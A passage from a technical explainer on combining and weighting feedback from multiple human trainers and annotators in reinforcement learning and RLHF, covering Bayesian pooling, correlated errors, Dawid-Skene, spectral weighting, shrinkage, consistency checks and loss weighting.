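Partial copying also weakens the evidence. Suppose the second trainer copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently. If the first trainer correctly said "right", the second will say "right" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the first trainer was mistaken, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The second label should therefore multiply the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 instead of 4.

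Trainers can make the same mistakes even if they never see each other's labels. For example, everyone who watches a robot in the same two-dimensional video may misjudge depth in the same clips. Suppose 5% of moves mislead every trainer, and each trainer is independently right about 84% of the time on the other moves, so that C is still 0.8 overall.

| Trainers who all say "right" | Odds from the multiplication rule | Actual odds |
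|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | about 11 to 1 |
| 10 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | about 3 to 1 |

Unanimous agreement among ten trainers is weaker evidence that a judgment is correct than unanimous agreement among three. Ten trainers who each make independent mistakes on 16% of moves will rarely all judge the same move correctly, so perfect agreement suggests that the move is misleading. The Bristol simulations could not have revealed this problem because their trainers made errors independently.

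### Counting a shared prior once

Multiplication can also count the same prior belief several times. Suppose a state has ten actions and exactly one is best, so each has a prior probability of 0.1. Two independent sources examine the same action, and each concludes that it has a 0.5 chance of being best. The combined probability should be 0.9, because each source's evidence raises the odds ninefold, and together they raise them from 1:9 to 9:1. Multiplying the sources' probabilities for "best" and for "not best", then normalizing, gives only 0.5 because it counts the low prior twice.

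But each source moved from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 1, so each one found evidence that multiplies the odds by 9. Together they multiply the prior odds by 81, which gives 81/9 = 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the two final odds gives only 1 × 1 = 1, because the low prior is in both of them. The agent has to divide by the prior odds once to correct this:

combined odds = odds from source 1 × odds from source 2 / prior odds.

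With more sources, it has to divide once for each source after the first.

This is why Erskine and colleagues divide by the prior. An equal prior cancels out when an agent compares all the actions in a state. It matters when the agent chooses which actions to ask about, because it considers a yes-or-no question about a single action. With ten actions, "no" starts out nine times as likely as "yes". Without the division, the agent would give the action in the example a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9. By their measure of uncertainty, the action would then seem about five times as uncertain as it is, and the agent might ask about it unnecessarily.

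A high prior causes the opposite error. Suppose 90% of an agent's moves are good, and three sources with no evidence about a particular move all report this base rate, which is odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, which is near certainty. Dividing by the prior odds twice restores the correct odds of 9 to 1.

When sources report probabilities that already include a prior, multiplying them counts the prior more than once. The Bristol rule for several trainers avoids this by multiplying only the evidence from their labels and including the agent's own policy once, as the prior.

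### Multiplying or averaging?

The obvious alternative to multiplying is averaging, which has two common forms. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average of the probabilities. Logarithmic, or geometric, pooling averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. The next table compares both with multiplication, assuming a prior of 0.5 and equal weights.

| Probabilities from the sources | Multiply | Average the log-odds | Average the probabilities |
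|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 0.99, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.5, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), which uses the last pair as an example, notes that one can interpret logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' Bayesian evidence. Multiplication adds up the evidence instead. With a prior of 0.5, the two methods always favour the same answer, because dividing a sum by the number of sources doesn't change its sign. But they assign that answer different probabilities, which affects what an Advise agent does because the agent also multiplies the result by a policy based on its own experience.

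Averaging the probabilities can change the answer itself, as in the third row. It also mostly ignores a source that is nearly certain something is false. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that, unlike this method, logarithmic pooling takes experts seriously when they assign low probabilities.

Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the choice between geometric pooling and multiplication depends on whether people base their opinions on shared or private information. If two doctors have read the same scan and both say 80%, the second opinion adds little evidence, so 80% is a sensible summary. If they ran different tests, the combined probability should be higher than 80%. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified only as a procedure for reaching a collective opinion, not on epistemic grounds.

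Most real groups of trainers fall somewhere between full independence and complete copying. In the earlier example of partial copying, the correct odds were 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, while multiplication gives 16 to 1 and averaging gives 4 to 1. An agent could add the log-odds and then shrink the sum, in this case to about 65%, but it would have to know how much the trainers copy each other.

Averaging wastes a lot of evidence if the trainers are independent. Ten independent trainers with C = 0.6 who all approve of a move should make the agent 98% sure, but either kind of averaging leaves it at 60%.

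With multiplication, however, a single overconfident source can badly distort the result. If it wrongly gives a good move a probability of 0.001, five independent trainers with C = 0.8 must all say "right" just to bring the odds back to about even. The ordinary average of those six probabilities is 0.67. Multiplication is therefore better when the sources are independent and their stated reliabilities are about right. Averaging the log-odds is safer when the sources may share information, and averaging the probabilities protects best against a source that is confidently wrong.

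### A mixture of voting and multiplying

*MTIRL* (multi-trainer interactive reinforcement learning; Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) combines a weighted vote with multiplication. It is meant for tasks where the environment gives little or no reward along the way. Several trainers mark an action as good or bad, and the system turns their answers into one positive or negative reward for the agent.

MTIRL keeps two running totals for each trainer, one of evidence that the trainer is right (α) and one of evidence that the trainer is wrong (β). It computes

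uncertainty = 2 / (α + β + 2)

trust = α / (α + β + 2) + base rate × uncertainty.

With a base rate of 0.5, a new trainer starts with a trust of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1. After 17 units of favourable evidence and 1 unit of unfavourable evidence, trust is 0.9 and uncertainty is 0.1. Trust serves as C here, and uncertainty describes how good the estimate is, although it depends only on the amount of evidence.

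For each decision, MTIRL calculates two probabilities that "good" is the correct answer. It calculates the first by multiplying as above, with each trainer's trust in place of C. The second is a weighted vote, the share of the total trust that belongs to trainers who said "good". MTIRL then takes a weighted average of the two, with the vote's share of the weight equal to the trainers' average uncertainty.

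The three trainers from the start have trust values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, each with an uncertainty of 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.80 for "good" and the vote gives 0.9/2.1 = 0.43, so the mixture is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.76. The combined judgment is therefore "good", and the agent gets a positive reward.

MTIRL then updates its trust in the trainers by treating its own decision as correct. The size of the update is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, here 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52. The first trainer gains 0.52 units of favourable evidence, and the other two each gain 0.52 units of unfavourable evidence.

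The vote is important at the beginning. If every trainer has a trust of 0.5, multiplying always gives exactly 0.5, so the gap is zero and trust never changes. A vote of three to two gives 0.6, which is enough to begin telling the trainers apart. With a vote, though, trust initially goes to whoever agrees with the majority. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers are better than chance.

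Their first experiment had 50 simulated trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each trainer had a 10% chance of answering any given question, so a typical question got about five answers. The researchers varied the trainers' average reliability and how much reliability differed between trainers, and ran each combination 100 times.

The mixture was more accurate than majority voting, weighted voting and multiplication alone in almost all conditions. Its results also varied less between runs than multiplication alone did. The difference from a competing method was statistically significant in 487 of 900 comparisons, so in many conditions it was hard to tell the methods apart.

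The voting methods did slightly better when all trainers were equally reliable and their reliability was below 0.75. This is expected, because a simple majority is the best rule for equally reliable, independent trainers, and any differences in their estimated trust are noise. When the trainers' reliability varied a lot (a standard deviation above 0.2), multiplication and the mixture beat the voting methods on average.

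MTIRL also stores all the trainers' answers about each action in each state, so it doesn't have to ask them every time. When the agent repeats an action in the same state, MTIRL recalculates the reward from the stored answers, using its latest trust values. It then asks the trainers again with a probability of one minus the gap. If "good" now has a probability of 0.95, the gap is 0.90 and the chance of a new question is 10%. If "good" has a probability of 0.60, the gap is 0.20 and the chance is 80%.

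Guo and colleagues tested this in a 10×10 grid with cliffs, using five simulated trainers. They compared the full system with a version that asked about each action only once and one that asked every time. The full system came closest to the best policy when the trainers' average reliability was between 0.55 and 0.9. The version that asked only once took almost twice as many training steps when reliability was below 0.8, because a wrong reward could trap the agent in a loop. The version that asked every time needed about ten times as many questions and still did worse. They think this was because a new set of answers could overturn a correct earlier one, so the accuracy of the feedback never improved.

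At an average reliability of 0.7, the agent got about 90% of the way to the best policy with five trainers and about 70% with one. However, the simulated trainers made independent errors, as in the Bristol experiments. MTIRL moves from voting to multiplying as it gathers evidence about each trainer, but it doesn't check whether trainers copy each other. Trainers who did would look more trustworthy, because they would agree more often.

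### Different kinds of feedback

The sources don't have to be different people. They can also be different kinds of feedback, such as ratings and demonstrations. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds for tasks such as making a virtual robot run:

- ratings of a short stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two stretches
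- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a stretch with a better one
- descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such descriptions.

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback and combined the models in two ways. The first was a plain average of the six predicted rewards. The second gave more weight to models with less uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, the researchers trained each reward model as several overlapping submodels and checked how much the submodels' predictions varied.

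The results depended on the task. For a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, combining the kinds of feedback worked as well as using the best single kind. For a walking robot called Walker2d, it did no better than the average single kind and sometimes did worse. Metz and colleagues mention poorly calibrated uncertainty as a possible reason.

The spread between submodels probably isn't a good measure of reliability, because it can indicate precision but doesn't reveal a bias they all share. If all the demonstrations contain the same bad habit, every submodel will learn it, and the submodels will get a high weight because they agree closely.

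In earlier trials on HalfCheetah, the researchers averaged smaller combinations of models, first putting their outputs on a common scale so that a model with large outputs wouldn't dominate the average. Every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections, the weakest type in these trials, did better than either type alone. Adding corrections seemed to hurt the larger combinations too.

It may be better to leave out a bad source than to average it in. But the researchers could identify the bad source because they knew the true reward, which is usually unknown in practice. Even comparing the learned rewards with the true ones might not have been enough to identify it. In a humanoid robot task, the reward model trained on demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward, yet an agent trained with that model performed almost as well as the expert.

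### When sources contradict each other

Averaging predicted rewards also hides disagreement, because the agent receives a single number whether its sources agree or not. In an example from Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A system that learns from her words becomes confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices becomes confident that she prefers cake. At least one of them must have made a wrong assumption about how Alice's behaviour relates to what she wants.

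*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) argues that multiplying two sources' probabilities fails when every possible reward function is very unlikely according to one source or the other, because rescaling the tiny products probably gives a useless result.

Suppose one source estimates the value to Alice of cake minus the value of toast at +3 and the other estimates it at −3, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the distributions gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The agent would then conclude that Alice hardly cares which she gets, and would be more confident in this than either source is in its own estimate, although neither estimate supports it. Averaging the two distributions keeps a peak at each value and gives a standard deviation of about 3.2, which better describes what the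 agent knows.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines reward functions from two sources into a distribution. It is designed to make the distribution broader when the sources conflict, while still letting the agent act where they agree. MIRD averages behaviour instead of reward values. It first picks a random share between 0 and 1. It then simulates a set of examples of behaviour, with that share coming from an agent pursuing the first reward function and the rest from an agent pursuing the second, and finds the single reward function that best explains them all. Repeating these steps many times produces the distribution.

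Every reward function in this distribution leads to behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of the two original behaviours. If the sources agree on some aspect of behaviour, so do all the reward functions in the distribution. Following any of these reward functions also provably earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two original ones.

MIRD can still be too narrow. In another example, Alice's assistant has to book one of four flights: $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours or $9 for 1 hour. One source suggests she wants the shortest flight and the other suggests she wants the cheapest. She may well prefer one of the middle two, but no mixture of the first and last flights costs $2 and takes 5 hours. A broader version, MIRD-IF, also combines parts of the two reward functions, such as the weight on price from one and the weight on time from the other, and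 some of these combinations favour the $2 flight.

The researchers compared MIRD and MIRD-IF in a simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough and then into cake or toast, or it can make pasta directly from the flour. One source strongly favours cake and the other toast, while both slightly favour pasta. Under MIRD, the robot should make dough, because both cake and toast need it. Under MIRD-IF, it should keep the flour, since each source could be wrong about its favourite dish and Alice might want pasta. The better choice depends on how wrong the sources might be. Trusting them too much can use up flour that Alice wanted for pasta, but a robot that trusts them too little never starts cooking.

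In a simpler test, both sources favoured cake, with values of 1 and 0.1. Multiplying normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 gave an average of 0.55 but left a 22% chance that cake was bad. This was the only one of the seven methods that did not lead to the cake being made. So multiplication can also lead to too much caution when the sources agree, if the errors assumed for them are too large.

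Krasheninnikov and colleagues treated both sources as equally trustworthy in these tests, but the random share could be adjusted to reflect reliability. For example, if the first source deserved more trust, MIRD could take 80% of the examples from it on average. The method would be hard to use on larger problems because each reward function in the distribution requires a separate round of simulation and fitting. Even in the small kitchen, the robot occasionally did nothing when it should have made dough.

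## How is reliability estimated from agreement between annotators?

Developers usually have no environment reward to check people who annotate chatbot responses against. Unless they have test questions with known answers, they have to compare annotators with each other or check whether each annotator answers similar questions consistently.

### What agreement reveals

Suppose two annotators each pick the better of two answers, and their errors are conditionally independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

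agreement = C₁ × C₂ + (1 − C₁) × (1 − C₂).

Rearranging this gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2C₁ − 1) × (2C₂ − 1).

The quantity 2C − 1 is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Annotators with C = 0.9 and C = 0.8 have values of 0.8 and 0.6. The product is 0.48, so they agree (1 + 0.48)/2 = 74% of the time.

One agreement rate isn't enough to find two unknown values of C. A rate of 74% would also fit one perfect annotator and one with C = 0.74. A third annotator solves this problem, because three people form three pairs. Say the first and second agree on 74% of comparisons, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left side of the formula is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third cancels everyone except the first annotator:

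(2C₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2C₁ − 1 is 0.8 and C₁ is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two annotators, without requiring any known correct answers.

However, the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the three values of C 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These three annotators, who are usually wrong, would agree with each other just as often as the three who are usually right. To choose between the two solutions, we have to assume that most annotators are better than chance. Hosseini and colleagues' method chose wrongly when three of its four annotators were adversarial.

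The calculation is also sensitive to chance. With 100 shared comparisons, an agreement rate of 62% is typically off by about 5 percentage points. If the second and third annotators had agreed on 57%, C₁ would be 1.02, which is impossible. Practical methods therefore fit all the annotators at once instead of solving for three at a time.

Published agreement figures are usually a single rate for a whole group. Páez Franco (2024) quotes two in *The Human Factor*. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers 63% of the time. Both figures date from the early years of chatbot training and may not describe today's annotators.

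If OpenAI's labellers were equally reliable and made independent errors, their agreement rate of 72.6% implies that each had a C of about 0.84. The Anthropic figure is more ambiguous because it measures agreement between two groups, researchers and crowd workers. It is consistent with a C of 0.75 for both groups, but also with 0.9 for the researchers and 0.66 for the crowd workers.

Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the reward-model formula that gives each annotator a rationality coefficient, β:

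P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(β × (score of A − score of B)).

At β = 0 the annotator picks at random, and a higher β means their choices follow the scores more closely. Two annotators with β = 1 agree 61% of the time if the answers' scores differ by 1 point and 91% if they differ by 3. An agreement rate of 63% might therefore come from careless annotators or from careful ones judging difficult comparisons.

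A single β per annotator, like a single C per trainer, can be too simple, so some researchers let β vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background.

### A table of errors for each annotator

A single C also hides which mistakes an annotator makes. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that gives each annotator a table of error rates instead. For each possible right answer, the table contains the probability of each label the annotator might give. Here is an example for someone who checks answers for harmful content:

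| Right answer | Annotator says "harmful" | Annotator says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70% | 30% |
| Harmless | 5% | 95% |

This person misses many harmful answers but rarely raises a false alarm. Their "harmful" label raises the odds that the answer is harmful by a factor of 0.70/0.05 = 14, while their "harmless" label lowers those odds only by a factor of about 3. If half the answers were harmful, their overall C would be 0.825, and a method that used only this number would change the odds by a factor of 4.7 for either label.

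Dawid and Skene fit these tables with expectation-maximisation. The 2021 Bristol agent used the same procedure, guided by its own experience. That guide is missing when there are only annotators' labels, so the first guess at each correct label usually comes from their votes. If two of three annotators call an answer harmful, it starts with a two-thirds probability of being harmful.

The method then fills in each annotator's table by counting their labels. A "harmful" label on that answer adds two thirds of a count to the "harmful" row and one third to the "harmless" row. Next, it uses the tables to recalculate each answer's probability. It multiplies the overall share of harmful answers by the matching entry from each annotator's table, does the same for harmless answers, and rescales the two results so they add up to 1. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

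The next table shows this process for the three annotators from the earlier example. It assumes that the number of comparisons is unlimited and that each annotator is equally likely to err whichever answer is right, so one value of C describes each annotator.

| Round | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
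| 5 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Settles at | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The first reliability estimates are too close together because each annotator is compared with a guess that includes their own vote. In later rounds, the better annotators have more influence on the guesses, which moves the estimates further apart.

The votes also settle the direction, because starting from them builds in the assumption that the majority is usually right.

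Estimating a full table takes a lot of data, because with five categories each annotator has 20 separate error rates. If 2% of answers belong to the most serious category, someone who labels 200 answers will see about four from that category, which is far too few to estimate its row of the table.

### Weighting a crowd by its pattern of agreement

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) used a faster method, the spectral meta-learner (Parisi et al., 2014), to train simulated robots from a crowd's preferences.

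The method records each choice as +1 or −1 and computes the covariance between every two annotators, which measures how strongly their choices vary together. If each option is equally often the better one, the covariance between two people is (2C₁ − 1) × (2C₂ − 1), the product from the agreement formula. The covariances between all pairs can therefore be computed from one number per person. The method looks for the numbers whose products best match the observed covariances. These numbers form the lead eigenvector of the covariance matrix and become the annotators' weights. The crowd's answer is the sign of the weighted sum of their choices.

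For annotators with C values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the ideal spectral weights are in the ratio 2 to 1.5 to 1. The log-odds weights are in the ratio 2.6 to 1.6 to 1, so the spectral method gives the best annotator somewhat too little influence.

In very small crowds the weights are even closer to equal, because the covariance matrix also includes entries that compare each annotator with themselves, and these contain no information about reliability. With only these three annotators, the weights would be in a ratio of about 1.3 to 1.2 to 1. The distortion is much smaller in a crowd of 15.

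Chhan and colleagues used simulated annotators, who chose between short clips of a robot moving. Each annotator had a random β and up to a 20% chance of an accidental slip, and some also gave slightly more weight to the end of a clip. Most were wrong on 15% to 40% of comparisons. An earlier study had found error rates of 12% to 37% among real people.

In tests on 100 random crowds of each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people), the spectral method made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds. The improvement was usually between 0 and 4 percentage points, and was larger when the annotators differed more in reliability. In nearly all crowds, the method also beat the best individual member.

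They then trained robots on labels from two crowds of 15 annotators. They had picked the first crowd because the spectral method's error rate there was about 4 points lower than majority voting's. With that crowd, robots trained on the spectral method's labels did better than robots trained on majority votes in all three tasks, and nearly as well as robots trained on perfect labels in two of them. The difference was smaller with the second crowd, where the two methods were about equally accurate. The first crowd's result is therefore closer to the best case than to the typical one.

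Chhan and colleagues think that small improvements in the labels compound, because a slightly better reward model leads to better behaviour, which the crowd then judges in the next round.

The weights can also reveal a group with different preferences. In one test, 11 simulated people wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and 4 wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the weights separated the two groups at about zero. After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer separated them. By then, the robot's faster attempts were also its higher ones, so the two groups preferred the same clips.

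In a larger test with 110 people in one group and 40 in the other, a standard clustering method recovered the groups from the early weights. Combining the labels within each group then gave an error rate of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

The method reverses the choices of anyone with a weight below zero. Reversing them makes sense for someone who deliberately mislabels clips, but not for someone who sincerely wants the robot to jump. The weights are the same in both cases, so a person would have to check what the group prefers before deciding what to do with its labels.

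### Annotators with few labels

In the experiments by Chhan and colleagues, every annotator judged every pair of clips, which is rarely affordable with real people. Suppose instead that 100 annotators each make 200 comparisons, and two people judge each comparison. Any two annotators will share only about two comparisons on average, so their agreement rate is almost useless on its own.

But each annotator still shares 200 comparisons with the rest of the group. If the average C is 0.8, someone with reliability C agrees with a randomly chosen colleague at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6 × C, so an agreement rate of 68% means a C of 0.8. The estimate is typically off by 5 to 6 percentage points, about twice the error from 200 test questions with known answers. Dawid and Skene's method can use such data because it multiplies only the entries of the people who labelled a given item.

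Developers also have to record who gave each label. Chhan and colleagues note that existing preference datasets typically don't include both annotator identifiers and several people's labels for the same item, partly because of the cost.

Many annotators will have given only a handful of labels, and their raw scores can be extreme by chance. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average:

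estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance between people / (variance between people + sampling variance of own score).

The variance between people measures how much true reliability differs within the group. The sampling variance measures how far a person's score is likely to be from their true reliability. As a person answers more questions, the sampling variance falls, so w rises towards 1 and the group average gets less weight.

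Suppose annotators' average accuracy is 0.65 on test questions with known answers and the variance between annotators is 0.01, so a typical annotator differs from the average by about 10 percentage points. The sampling variance of an annotator's measured accuracy is roughly 0.65 × 0.35 divided by the number of questions they answer.

| Correct answers | Own score | w | Shrunken estimate of C | Log-odds weight |
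|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 40 of 200 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.25 | −1.12 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The first two people have the same raw score, but the one who got 1 out of 5 was probably unlucky, and their labels keep a small positive weight. The one who got 40 out of 200 is almost certainly wrong more often than right, so it makes sense to reverse their labels. Shrinkage keeps the person with a perfect score on five questions from getting an infinite weight.

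This formula matches the one for the learning rate in the 2021 Bristol method, with the group average replacing the old estimate. The group average has a precision of 1/0.01 = 100, and an estimate from five questions has a precision of about 22, so w is 22/122. Using the formula is equivalent to starting every annotator with about 23 imaginary answers, 65% of them correct. The differences between annotators determine that number, whereas Erskine and colleagues chose their 100 imaginary labels by hand.

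We can estimate the variance between people by taking the variance of the raw scores and subtracting the part that chance would produce. If everyone answers 20 questions, chance produces a variance of about 0.011. If the raw scores have a variance of 0.021, the estimated variance between people is 0.01. If chance explains all of the variation, w is zero and everyone's estimate is the group average.

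Shrinkage reduces the average error, but it can make individual estimates worse. For example, an expert and a saboteur with five answers each will both get reliability estimates fairly close to the average.

### Differences in how people use a rating scale

Shrinkage can also correct for personal rating habits. Some people rarely give more than 60 points out of 100, while others give at least 80, so their scores can differ a lot even if they rank the answers identically.

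Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested such a correction on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. A single reward model, trained on everyone's preferences, first scores each answer. The correction then predicts each person's rating as

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset.

The offset describes how generous a rater is, and the slope describes how strongly their ratings respond to quality. PEBS fits both numbers for each rater and shrinks them towards the group averages, without retraining the reward model.

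With the variances reported for PRISM, w for the offset is about 0.56 for someone with 6 ratings and 0.91 for someone with 50. If a person's ratings average 20 points higher than the group's offset would predict, PEBS adds about 11 points to its predictions for that person if they have 6 ratings, and about 18 if they have 50.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters who each gave at least six ratings, repeatedly holding back a fifth of each person's ratings and predicting them from the rest. The table shows the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight.

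| Correction | Error in points | Compared with one correction for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| Same slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate slope and offset, no shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.0% lower |
| Separate slope and offset, with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.6% lower |

Most of the improvement came from correcting for each person separately, and shrinkage added a little more. Shrinkage matters most for people with few ratings. Separate corrections needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common correction without shrinkage, but with it they were better from 5 ratings per person, though still worse at around 3.

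The offset mattered much more than the slope. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.5%, and some of this benefit remained even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores. So PEBS mainly estimates how generously each person rates.

The improvement was smaller in a stricter test that held back whole conversations. PEBS reduced the error by 5.9%, compared with 8.1% for P-GenRM, a method that groups similar users. PEBS reduced the error by 9.7% on a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were.

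Predictions of which answer a person would prefer were 68.3% accurate both with and without the correction. This follows from the formula, because adding an offset or multiplying by a positive slope never changes which of two answers gets the higher predicted rating. The correction does change the size of the gap between the ratings, which some training methods use.

PEBS therefore doesn't estimate reliability in the sense of C. It also assumes that everyone's ratings are equally noisy. If a careful rater and an erratic one have rated the same answers, PEBS relies equally on their personal slopes and offsets.

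The method reduced the error for 71.9% of raters and increased it for the rest. Raj warns that it pulls estimates for people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, which could be a problem if those people come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. Demographics would have been a poor substitute for individual ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, region and education, only gender had a statistically reliable link to rating habits, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

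### Checking people against themselves

All these methods judge a person by how they compare with the group. Asking the same person the same question twice doesn't require a group at all. If a person's slips are independent, the agreement formula applies with the same C twice:

2 × self-agreement − 1 = (2C − 1)².

For the crowdworkers in the study by Yu and colleagues, whose self-agreement was 76.3%, this gives a C of about 0.86, or less if they sometimes repeated the same mistake.

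In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether annotators have preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They propose four checks based on survey research:

| Check | What inconsistent answers may indicate | Tested in the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same item later | The person has no real opinion | Yes, on PRISM |
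| Change the wording but not the meaning | The person forms a judgment on the spot | Yes, on PluriHarms and in a small survey |
| Swap the order of two answers | The person makes little effort | No, only proposed |
| Ask several questions about the same value | The person has no coherent position | Only indirectly, through inconsistency within a theme |

Repeating a comparison with the order of the two answers swapped can catch annotators whom simple repetition misses. Someone who always picks the first answer will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict themselves every time it changes. Someone who picks the first answer 30% of the time without thinking, and otherwise has a firm preference, will give consistent answers after a swap 70% of the time.

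For the repetition check, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt by the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 such cases, with an average difference of 35 points. One person rated an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as having no real opinion behind them, mostly because the content was a greeting or a simple fact. They attributed another 14 to judgments formed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 points the first time and 54 the second. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. The researchers acknowledge that the classification is their own interpretation, and nobody asked the annotators what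 they were thinking.

It is unclear how common such contradictions are in PRISM. The paper reports that 136 of 683 near-identical pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points, and that the average difference across all 683 was 23.7 points. For both to be true, the 136 pairs would have to differ by more than 58 points on average, which seems unlikely because the exact repeats among them differed by an average of 35. The real share of contradictions may be well above 20%.

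The wording check used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives' education and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one annotator rated the first request 100 and the second 0.

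Four other pairs differed in a way that should have made one prompt more harmful, but in 7.9% of cases people rated the milder prompt as clearly worse. These results depend on the researchers' judgment of which prompts are equivalent and which are worse. In the supplementary survey, only two of the 15 participants (about 13%) reacted strongly to the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Choosing which annotators to trust can therefore change what a model learns to classify as harmful.

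This doesn't necessarily mean the stricter verdicts are better. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so some of the link between consistency and strictness may come from people who rate everything near the top of the scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in how consistent annotators were, and that even people who passed attention checks contradicted themselves. Developers would therefore have to measure consistency directly, and the researchers suggest repeating a small subset of items to limit the cost. With only ten repeated yes/no questions, a self-agreement rate of 80% is typically off by about 13 percentage points, so these scores would need shrinkage too.

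They also propose combining the four checks into one reliability score for each annotator and multiplying that annotator's contribution to the reward model's training loss by the score. The score could be the average of the four results or the lowest one. An annotator who scores 0.9 on three checks and 0.5 on the fourth would get 0.8 using the average and 0.5 using the lowest result.

Neither rule corrects for chance agreement. A person who answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin will repeat their own answer half the time, so the repetition check would give them a weight of about 0.5, while Bayes' rule would give them zero. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would produce a better reward model.

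## What does weighting by reliability do to the training of a model?

Ghafouri and colleagues propose using reliability to weight the training loss. Developers can also use it to change the target that a comparison sets for the model, or to subtract the errors they expect the labels to contain. These methods have quite different effects, even with the same estimate of C.

### What one comparison does

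A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits an example, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Let Δ be the score of the answer the annotator preferred minus the score of the other answer. The standard loss for a reward model is

loss = −log σ(Δ).

This is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

Training uses the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each model parameter. With this loss, a comparison pushes Δ upwards with strength 1 − σ(Δ), the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator rejected. The push is 0.5 at Δ = 0, 0.12 at Δ = 2 and 0.88 at Δ = −2. Comparisons that the model already predicts well therefore have little influence on it, whoever made them.

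Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the reward model's score with one based on the language model's own probabilities:

score of an answer = τ × log(its probability now / its probability before this training).

The formula comes from the usual training objective, which favours high-scoring answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with τ setting the strength of the penalty. (Rafailov and colleagues call this setting β, but here β is the rationality coefficient.) For any reward function, the best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/τ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives the formula above plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract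 one answer's score from another's.

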